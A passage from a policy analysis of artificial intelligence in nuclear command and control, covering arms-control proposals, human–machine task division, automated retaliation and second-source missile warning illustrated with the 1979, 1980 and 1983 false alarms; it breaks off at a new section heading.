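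The declaration does not define "reckless". No government thinks its own use of AI is reckless, so a treaty in these words would forbid very little until negotiators had agreed on what careful integration requires. They would then be discussing testing, second sources and explanations, much as the P5 would under the 2025 framework. The declaration also does not specify which states should join the treaty or how anyone would check compliance. It states clearly that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, but most nuclear-armed states already accept that.

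The signatories also want larger changes, including lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. Ending launch on warning would remove the deadline in Blair's timetable and free more time for checking a machine's report than any rule about software could. The signatories want every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews of how its own nuclear systems could fail or be misused, including through manipulation by AI. A government can start such a review without anyone else's agreement.

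### A proposal for two countries, and one for none in particular

American and Chinese experts have suggested that their two governments go first. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, completing 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and notes that they can take up a subject before governments have settled their positions.

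Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) presents one American and one Chinese view, which Baptista and Chen (2026) summarise for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines against AI autonomously deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare, and creating a military hotline for AI incidents.

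Both versions are narrower than the P5 framework's ban on cyberattacks against NC3, because they still allow attacks that a person orders. Sisson notes that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack or an AI system had malfunctioned. Her rule would prevent some accidents, but a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network would still have to decide how to respond without knowing whether a human had sent it.

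Jiang also suggests, perhaps more usefully, that the two countries define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Russia, by contrast, cites the same problem as a reason to keep the term out of agreements. The Brookings–Tsinghua group already has some practice at defining terms, having produced three reports on AI terminology.

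The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project that needs no agreement between states. The network runs it with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. The partners consider earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot", and they think the human-in-the-loop principle cannot prevent every kind of accident. They plan to draw up a menu of specific safeguards for the American system and test them in tabletop exercises, which are role-played crises. Then they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the safeguards would work there.

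Some of the safeguards in Firebreaks probably won't transfer easily to other countries. In the United States the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas in India, as Su and colleagues explain, a political council authorises their use and a separate executive council advises it. A safeguard for what appears on a president's screen would need redesigning for a committee. Still, Firebreaks could supply detail that has been worked through in an exercise, which the other proposals mostly lack.

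| Proposal | Members | Legal force | Scope | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 framework, 2025 | P5, later all nuclear-armed states | Political; status of the bans unclear | Warning, advice, launch and attacks on NC3 | Add AI to P5 talks, or issue a leaders' statement |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Not specified | Treaty | "Reckless" integration of AI into NC3 | Not specified; fail-safe reviews could start at once |
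| SIPRI's capability option | Ideally all nuclear-armed states | International ban | Autonomous nuclear weapon systems | Talks in existing forums |
| SIPRI's behavioural option | Two states or a region | Agreement or voluntary code | Conduct of AI-equipped forces | Talks that build on the 2014 naval code |
| US–Chinese expert proposal, 2026 | China and the United States | Not settled | AI launch decisions; autonomous attacks on NC3 and vital infrastructure | Shared definition of human control |
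| Firebreaks | Single states, starting with the United States | None | Safeguards inside nuclear operations | Tabletop exercises |

The P5 framework is the broadest of the proposals, but it depends on five governments that barely cooperate. It would also start without India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which would join later, if at all. Su and colleagues consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic for now. They propose using existing forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI, to develop ideas that the P5 or a UN body could take up later.

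### Where official talks stand

The only official talks on AI with much momentum in 2026 are between China and the United States. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, they did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. Later that month the two leaders agreed in Beijing to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue.

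The United States and China made their plans for an AI dialogue more definite at the White House in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The American account also mentions a channel for reporting incidents, and the Chinese account affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower mistrust without limiting weapons.

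In late November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that they agreed humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work. When Baptista and Chen wrote in September, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

Some American analysts would keep arms control out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. This might well be easier to sustain, but it would not change the definition of human control, because governments have to negotiate a shared definition.

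### Whether a short declaration helps

Supporters of a declaration see it as a first step. Before the Beijing summit, CNAS advised Trump to reaffirm human control and then move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, proposes bringing Britain, France and Russia into the Chinese–American consensus. Experts would then break nuclear decision-making into steps and identify the risks at each one. Sun, a fellow at Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and suggests looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

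Critics think the principle of human control leaves most of the danger in place. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little about the real risks of unintended launch. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that "human in the loop" is necessary but "woefully insufficient". The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations.

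Events in the two years since the Biden–Xi statement mostly support the critics. Its successors extend human control from nuclear weapons to AI in general and then to major military decisions, but none defines what human control means. The Future of Life Institute and its co-author present their leaders' statement as a sequel to the P5's January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war, but that statement did no better. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and their own framework notes that communication among the five has since broken down.

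There have been few binding rules for declarations to crowd out, so it doesn't follow that they do. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Its analysts doubt that the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt, but think AI in the nuclear domain might offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI questions.

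States can find it hard to agree on even a single sentence. In 2023 the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI. Su and colleagues report that it dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons after officials from states without such weapons questioned it. More recently, China and the United States both declined to join another declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

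The bigger risk is a declaration with narrow wording. China and Russia have not accepted the phrase about "informing" nuclear decisions, so a text that all five states would sign today would probably cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun's plan has this problem, because Britain and France would adopt a narrower principle than the one they announced in 2022. A government that wanted to rely on unchecked AI summaries could then cite the joint text as the agreed standard. The declaration in the P5 framework avoids this by covering decision support and communications, but it sets no deadline for the detailed rules that should follow.

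The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary that favours confidence-building measures while treaty talks go on, suggests that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A better text could state these requirements in one paragraph of a leaders' statement, and each government could test its own warning and briefing procedures against them.

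## Dividing tasks between people and machines

A promise of human control gives a duty officer little guidance until someone specifies which tasks people do and which machines do. Research on automation offers a way to do this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people share with machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. At the decision stage, for example, a machine might list every option, recommend one, act once a person approves, or act unless a person stops it in time.

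Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automating a task changes people's work rather than simply removing it, and can give them the added task of coordinating with the machine. An officer who no longer sorts radar tracks has to judge whether the sorting software is working properly, which may be harder than sorting the tracks.

### Nuclear tasks in the four stages

In an American alert, satellites and radars acquire the information. Analysis begins when the warning teams judge whether the data indicate an attack and how confident they are. The decision stage includes preparing options, recommending one and choosing one. The last stage runs from writing the order to launching the missiles.

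Machines already do parts of nuclear command and control. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that the rule-based software in use often performs well in predictable settings and badly in new ones, because it can only follow the rules it has. This limitation matters because any nuclear crisis is likely to be new in some respect.

If software finishes an analysis sooner than a human analyst would, people could have more time to assess the result, as the Future of Life Institute observes. But if both sides use the software to act faster, neither gains an advantage, and both may end up leaving more decisions to machines.

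Automating the early stages of a decision can also weaken human control over the later ones. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a command chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person taking part. The leader is technically in the loop but has no good way to tell whether the recommendation is reliable.

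### Lin's five principles

Lin thinks the serious questions lie between two extremes. Nobody objects to auto-complete in an officer's word processor, and nobody seriously proposes letting a chatbot order a launch. For the uses in between, he suggests five principles:

- People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
- The risks and benefits of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
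- States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in this field, because they could not verify them.
- A state can reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
- In the right setting, AI can strengthen human control.

He puts people at the centre partly because he thinks a decision on nuclear use calls for wisdom, compassion and mercy. His examples of AI that strengthens control concern access to the weapons. Software could continuously screen the records of staff with nuclear duties and flag concerns for a human reviewer, or recognise authorised people by how they walk.

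The article advises choosing carefully where to use AI and lists six conditions that make it less risky. The risk is lower when mistakes do little harm, when civilian companies already do something similar, and when people have time to review the output. It is also lower when there is a clear right answer to check against, when the rest of the system can work without the AI, and when people can limit the damage if it fails.

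Predicting which missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, but very few hold for recommending a response to an incoming attack, where the stakes are extremely high and reviewers have only minutes. There has also been no nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed states to check the advice against, and nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

Lin sees no common scale for weighing the conditions, so he suggests looking at how many of them hold. This method is easy to apply, but it gives the lack of a civilian counterpart the same weight as the lack of any way to limit the damage. For nuclear tasks, having no way to limit the damage should probably be enough to rule out a use.

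The table below divides the main tasks between people and machines. P marks an entry from a published proposal, E marks existing American practice, and I marks an inference from the four stages and the safeguards discussed in this section.

| Task and stage | An algorithm may | A person must | Who can overrule | Published source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect launches (acquire) | Filter noise and merge sensor data (P) | Have another source to compare (P) | Warning officers can reject a track (I) | Future of Life Institute |
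| Judge whether an attack is under way (analyse) | Offer an estimate (P) | Assess the estimate (P), after recording his or her own judgement (I) | Warning officers, then their commanders (I) | Future of Life Institute |
| Draw up war plans in peacetime (select) | Propose targets and flight paths (P) | Review them before adoption (P) | Planning staff and commanders (I) | Lin |
| Present options during an alert (select) | Retrieve and compare plans that people have already approved (I) | Choose what to recommend (I) | The president can reject the advice (E) | None |
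| Decide on nuclear use (select) | Make no choice (P) | Decide (P) | Nobody can overrule the president (E) | Future of Life Institute |
| Send the order (carry out) | Pick the fastest secure route (P) | Confirm that the right order arrived (I) | Communications officers can change the route (I) | General Neuman's suggestion |
| Launch (carry out) | Never start a launch (P), but question or delay one (I) | Authenticate the order and act in pairs (E) | A named officer can cancel the delay (I) | Future of Life Institute, for the ban on starting |

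Experts disagree most about AI's role in the options that leaders see during an alert. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, rates AI decision support as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but calls for more research. The Institute for Security and Technology counts decision support among the three riskiest uses of AI, and Lin considers AI poorly suited to recommending courses of action. The dispute is partly about terminology, because "decision support" covers both a display of ready forces and a ranked list of strikes, which leaves less of the choice to people.

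### Who judges first

One possible rule would require a warning officer to record a judgement before seeing the machine's. This is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who has already written "probably a sensor fault" at least has a reason to hesitate when the software reports an attack.

Medical researchers have tested this rule, and their results should worry its supporters. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which doctors made diagnoses with help from a simulated AI. In one, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomly assigned some to give a diagnosis, see the AI's answer and then revise their own, while the others saw the AI's answer together with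 the recording. In the other experiment, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee scans, half of them under each procedure.

The AI was right about 70% of the time on the ECGs and 80% on the knee scans. The table gives the doctors' accuracy when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation. The margins of error are 3 to 8 percentage points.

| Readers | Without AI | Doctor judges first | AI answers first |
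|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |
| Knee scans, less expert | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more expert | 81% | 85% | 85% |

On the ECGs, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did far better than those who judged first, and better than the AI alone. Putting the AI first also had a significant benefit in the knee-scan experiment, but it came from the scans for which the radiologists were also shown a map of the regions that had influenced the AI. Accuracy on those scans was 73% to 80% when the radiologist judged first and 83% to 86% when the AI did.

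Cabitza and colleagues had expected the AI's answer to bias doctors who saw it early. They suggest that doctors who committed to an answer first may have stuck to it even when the AI was right. Alternatively, reading another interpretation at the outset may have made doctors think harder. The experiments did not test either explanation.

So the order of judgement can matter a great deal, and judging first can make people less accurate. But this doesn't show that warning officers should see the machine's answer first. Doctors see both sick and healthy patients every week, whereas the right answer in nuclear warning has always been that no nuclear attack was coming. How officers respond to a rare false alarm matters most, and average accuracy over a mixed set of cases is a poor measure of that. The ECG readers also saw correct advice in each of their first five cases, which may have taught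 them to trust it, and they were answering an online questionnaire, where the stakes were far lower than in nuclear warning.

In the same study, the AI led doctors to change about one diagnosis in 20 on the knee scans and three in 20 on the ECGs, and just under half of those changes resulted in mistakes. The study could measure this only because the doctors had recorded a first answer. For that reason, Cabitza and colleagues still recommend that people judge first when an organisation introduces AI, and at regular intervals afterwards, to catch growing bias or fading skills. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analysed seven clinical studies, and people judged first in all of them.

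Nuclear forces could follow that advice in training without slowing a real alert. The United States also has warning teams at two commands, so one team could make its judgment before seeing the software's estimate while the other used the estimate from the start. Commanders would then have one assessment made without the software's estimate and one made with it, but they would need a procedure for settling a disagreement within minutes.

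The rule can also fail if the software has already filtered the data on the officer's screen, because the officer's judgement is then not independent of the machine. Time pressure is another problem. In Blair's timetable the teams report about three minutes after the first detection, which leaves very little time for two careful judgements. A hurried officer may enter "medium confidence" each time and wait for the computer's result.

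### A machine that may object but not begin

Another rule would let software question or delay an action but never start one. The Future of Life Institute's framework keeps the initiation and execution of nuclear decisions with people, and this rule would extend it by allowing software to object. For instance, software at a launch centre might hold an order whose launch time had already passed and ask the crew to confirm it.

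The rule exists because a machine that wrongly starts a launch does irreversible damage, while one that wrongly objects causes a delay.

Under launch on warning, however, a president may have only minutes to launch the missiles, so a hold that nobody can explain may amount to a veto. That breaks the "always" half of the always/never rule, and an enemy who learned how to trigger such holds could disarm a country without firing. Someone therefore has to be able to cancel a hold. If the software imposes holds too often in exercises, crews will learn to cancel them by habit, and the holds will no longer work as a safeguard.

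It is also hard to define what counts as starting something. Software that raises its estimate from "medium" to "high" does not launch anything, but the change may trigger the conference that gives the president a deadline. The rule prevents the machine from taking the last step, but still allows its output to push people towards that step.

### What an air gap can stop

The P5 framework supports the ban on machine-started launches with an air gap between the launch command and the warning and advisory systems. Because no cable connects them, a faulty warning program cannot send a launch order.

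Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, as evidence that disconnecting a system from the internet does not make it safe from hacking. Staff still bring software updates, maintenance laptops and memory sticks into disconnected facilities, and any of these can carry malicious code.

Some information has to cross the gap for the system to work. If AI helps Strategic Command tailor a new option during a crisis, the new targets must reach the missiles. A person could retype them, but this is slow and could introduce errors. Engineers could instead build a link that carries data in one direction, but then the separation is no longer complete and safety depends on that link.

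An air gap also doesn't prevent a president from acting on a false warning. The order would be genuine and would reach the crews on the other side of the gap through the proper channel.

### Older safeguards against human failure

Nuclear forces had controls on their own people long before machine learning became a concern. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Coded locks, which Americans call permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Crews authenticate orders by comparing the codes in them with codes they already hold. According to Lin, every known system also relies on a human chain of command to pass on authorised orders and block any others.

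Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, groups such safeguards by purpose. His article for Forethought, a research organisation, is about future armed forces in general. Each soldier whom an obedient machine replaces is one fewer person who might question or refuse an order, so control of the whole force could come to depend on a single point at the top. Nuclear command has long had a similar problem, and Torges draws three kinds of protection from it:

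- **Integrity of command** ensures that forces act only on genuine orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force a single compromised part can reach, and avoids weaknesses that many parts share.
- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Coded locks and authentication protect integrity. Separate launch crews provide some containment, because each controls only part of the arsenal. The two-person rule stops a single rogue officer, but it is not a check on whether a genuine order is wise, and the president can give one without anyone's agreement. The American system is therefore much stronger on integrity than on soundness.

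Torges has a plausible explanation for that kind of imbalance. Commanders want integrity and containment because these protect their control, but soundness restricts them and usually requires their consent.

AI in the warning system makes the imbalance matter more. If a flawed program convinces the president that an attack has begun, the launch order that follows is genuine, so the older safeguards all work as intended and the missiles leave. Only a check on the warning or on the decision could prevent this. Containment also matters, because if both warning commands use the same model, one flaw can mislead both. The next safeguard to consider is therefore a second source that fails in different ways.

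### The case for automated retaliation

A few strategists would remove people from the decision to retaliate. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike could cripple the command system before anyone ordered retaliation. On this view, an enemy would have less reason to attack if it knew that a machine would retaliate anyway.

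The Soviet Perimeter system served the same purpose. Once someone switched it on, it checked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. Schwartz and Horowitz write that an officer would still have made the launch decision. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a more drastic design that would have launched all the remaining missiles automatically. It also reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty". A former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither remark makes clear how much an officer can still decide.

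A serious argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack has less need to launch on warning, and can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Perimeter also reacted to explosions on Soviet soil, which are harder to mistake than a flash on an infrared sensor. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt their forces could survive a first strike. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

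In their August 2026 commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automated nuclear launch could be used offensively. Russia might invade Estonia and announce that computers would fire a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. A human leader's threat to do this is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. A computer would fire regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. This resembles a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other can swerve.

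The two researchers tested the idea on British respondents, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO. Members of Parliament then read two explicit nuclear threats, one that left the decision to Putin and one that left it to a computer. The other respondents read only one of the two.

In a study of 800 members of the public, participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. One in five strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line when the computer had control, compared with about one in nine when Putin did. A later study of about 1,060 people dropped the sentence stating that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness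 to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The 117 members of Parliament are better evidence of how a government might react. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both kinds of threat, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down. Both explanations are guesses. The result is also weaker than the theory predicted, because automation affected the politicians' willingness to concede but not their estimate of the risk.

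### The replies

Respondents in the experiment were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would rarely be that certain. It would also have to consider whether Putin had secretly kept a way to switch the system off, as any sensible leader would. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubt could weaken the threat. The threat depends on opponents seeing that a leader has given up control, and they cannot see whether software still has an override.

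They do not recommend such systems. In the public survey, explicit threats raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament compared with the vague warning, so a state that coerced its neighbours this way might later face better-armed neighbours. The public also rated the likelihood of an accidental launch over 13 points higher with the computer in charge, although the ratings from members of Parliament did not differ significantly.

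The strongest objection to automated launch is the risk of error. A person can hesitate over a strange warning, check with another command or accept an enemy's late concession, but a machine that fires on set conditions will fire whenever it registers them, whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a hacker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advises against it. Shanahan holds that authorising and executing a launch should remain solely with human leaders.

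AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger of AI starting a nuclear war is remote because leaders are very unlikely to let a machine make the launch decision or even ask one for advice. But leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate do give up some control. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, and Moscow built Perimeter. The claim about advice also overlooks the staff who brief leaders and may use AI to prepare their briefings.

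Changing a country's nuclear posture is an alternative to automating retaliation. Lin notes that retiring missiles in fixed silos would remove weapons that a president might feel forced to use on warning, but takes no position on whether the United States should do it. Submarines at sea can already retaliate after an attack, so an automatic launcher would add little for a country that has them and could start a war by mistake. This argument is less persuasive for a state with a small land-based arsenal whose leaders expect to die in the first strike.

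## Checking an algorithm's warning against a second source

The second-source rule in the Future of Life Institute's framework gives operators something to compare with a probabilistic system's output. It doesn't specify how different the other source must be or what operators should do if the two disagree.

American missile warning has for decades used a stricter version of this check, pairing infrared satellites with radar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an inquiry by two US senators, describes this "dual phenomenology" as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but it gives radar nothing to track. If a dead rocket stage falling out of orbit looks like a missile on radar, the satellite should detect no rocket flame, because the stage's motor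 burned out long ago.

The practice continued after the Cold War. A 2011 Strategic Command document defines warning coverage as the ability to detect a launch with both infrared and radar. The Nautilus Institute obtained the document under freedom-of-information law, and Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

### How much a second alarm adds

Bayes' rule shows what a second source is worth. It gives the chance of an attack after an alarm, using the chance beforehand and how often the alarm sounds with and without an attack:

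odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm in an attack ÷ chance of an alarm without one)

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one alert window, a short period in which officers must judge a warning, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that each source detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet windows. An alarm from one source multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. This raises them from about 1 to 100,000 to about 990 to 100,000, which is still only about a 1% chance of attack.

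In 100 million windows, there would be 1,000 attacks. The first source would detect 990 of them, but it would also give about 100,000 false alarms because there are so many quiet windows. About 99 in 100 of its alarms would therefore be false.

In the same example, a second source whose errors are independent of the first's confirms 980 of the 990 detected attacks but repeats only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sources give a warning, the chance of an attack is 980 in 1,080, or about 91%.

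If half of the first source's false alarms also trigger the second, there are 50,000 false double alarms instead of 100, and the chance drops to about 2%. The second source then adds almost nothing. The table shows how quickly this happens.

| Share of the first source's false alarms that also trigger the second | Double alarms in attacks | Double alarms in quiet windows | Chance of attack after two alarms |
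|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 980 | 50,000 | 2% |

Two sources can look nearly independent because 99 in 100 false alarms affect only one of them, yet an alarm from both can still be no more likely to be real than false.

A second source is also useful when it detects nothing. With the same invented numbers, the chance of attack is about 1 in 10,000 if the second source fails to confirm the alarm. But this applies only once the second sensor could have detected the missiles. In Blair's timetable the radars detect nothing until minute 10, so the lack of a radar detection before then is no reason to dismiss a satellite warning.

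The result also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was before the alarm. If officers in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm raises it to about 50%, and two alarms from the half-dependent pair raise it to about two-thirds. The same false alarm from the same equipment is therefore more believable in a crisis, when people are also most likely to act on it.

### Three false alarms

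On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack, used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow reached the live display. It describes press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. After months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, wrote that testers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

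In a report accompanying Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had recognised the error. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Some of the sensor data went straight to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that a conference of officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes, but a short history, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, although the president was not aboard.

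A faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly checked its lines by sending the other command posts messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more.

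Officers there phoned NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of a launch but could not see what their own equipment was transmitting. Hart and Goldwater recount that the command posts rejected the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. This took only minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines. The crews started them again on 6 June, when the fault recurred as NORAD tried to reproduce it.

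Before the warning-system failures of November 1979 and June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Afterwards, in most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the force. NORAD also changed its line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and built a separate test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that both failures had been preventable. It predicted that false indications from the sensors would recur, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

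In both American cases the sensors worked, and the fault lay in the computers and communications behind them. Two kinds of sensor would have helped much less if every reading had passed through NORAD's equipment. Current plans to use AI to merge sensor data into one picture should take account of this. If the merged picture replaces the separate displays, officers will lose the comparison that exposed both errors. Agahi's suggestion to use AI to detect failing sensors is good, but it would not have caught a test scenario or a bad chip downstream of the sensors.

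The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor. Soviet warning satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflected light was less likely to cause confusion. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. The computer reported five missiles.

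Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite-monitoring bunker, judged the warning false, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellite system, and that the more reliable ground radars, which could have picked up missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but in other accounts he reported it to them as false. Either way, the decision to launch was not his, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done had he told them the attack was real.

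The Soviet Union apparently responded by placing satellites in a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view free of sun glint. This removed a shared cause of error, though it was not dual phenomenology, because the new satellites also watched from space for launches. Two sensors of the same type can therefore be independent with respect to glint. Using different types does not guarantee independence, since a satellite and a radar are not independent if one computer handles the data from both.

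### What the officers' success proves

Brown told Carter that the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had evaluated the false data correctly in June 1980, and that the United States had never been close to starting a nuclear war. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that officers who could see contradictory data recognised the errors within minutes.

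Duty officers sometimes did better than their instructions. In October 1979 a West Coast radar indicated, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought the defence secretary and the national security adviser into an emergency call. Software following the written procedure would have placed the call, but the officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

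However, all of these alarms were false, so they can't show whether people would recognise a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" after the June alarm and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data.

Petrov's reasoning also depended on the false alarm showing only a few missiles. Forden thinks that if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own by mistake. The 1979 test scenario showed a large, realistic attack, and the officers needed sensor data to rule it out.

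The American alarms also came at fairly quiet moments. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been jumpier during a serious confrontation with Moscow, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Petrov's alarm did come at a tense time, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). His calm is therefore more impressive than the American officers', but it is a single case.

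A trained model could also make errors that are harder to spot than random 2s, because its false attack might look entirely plausible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct. The officers in 1980 could compare a number with a sensor display. There is no such display for an AI forecast of what Moscow intends, although the second-source rule covers decision support too. The nearest equivalent might be an assessment by analysts who have not seen the forecast and work from different intelligence.

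### Two algorithms trained on different data

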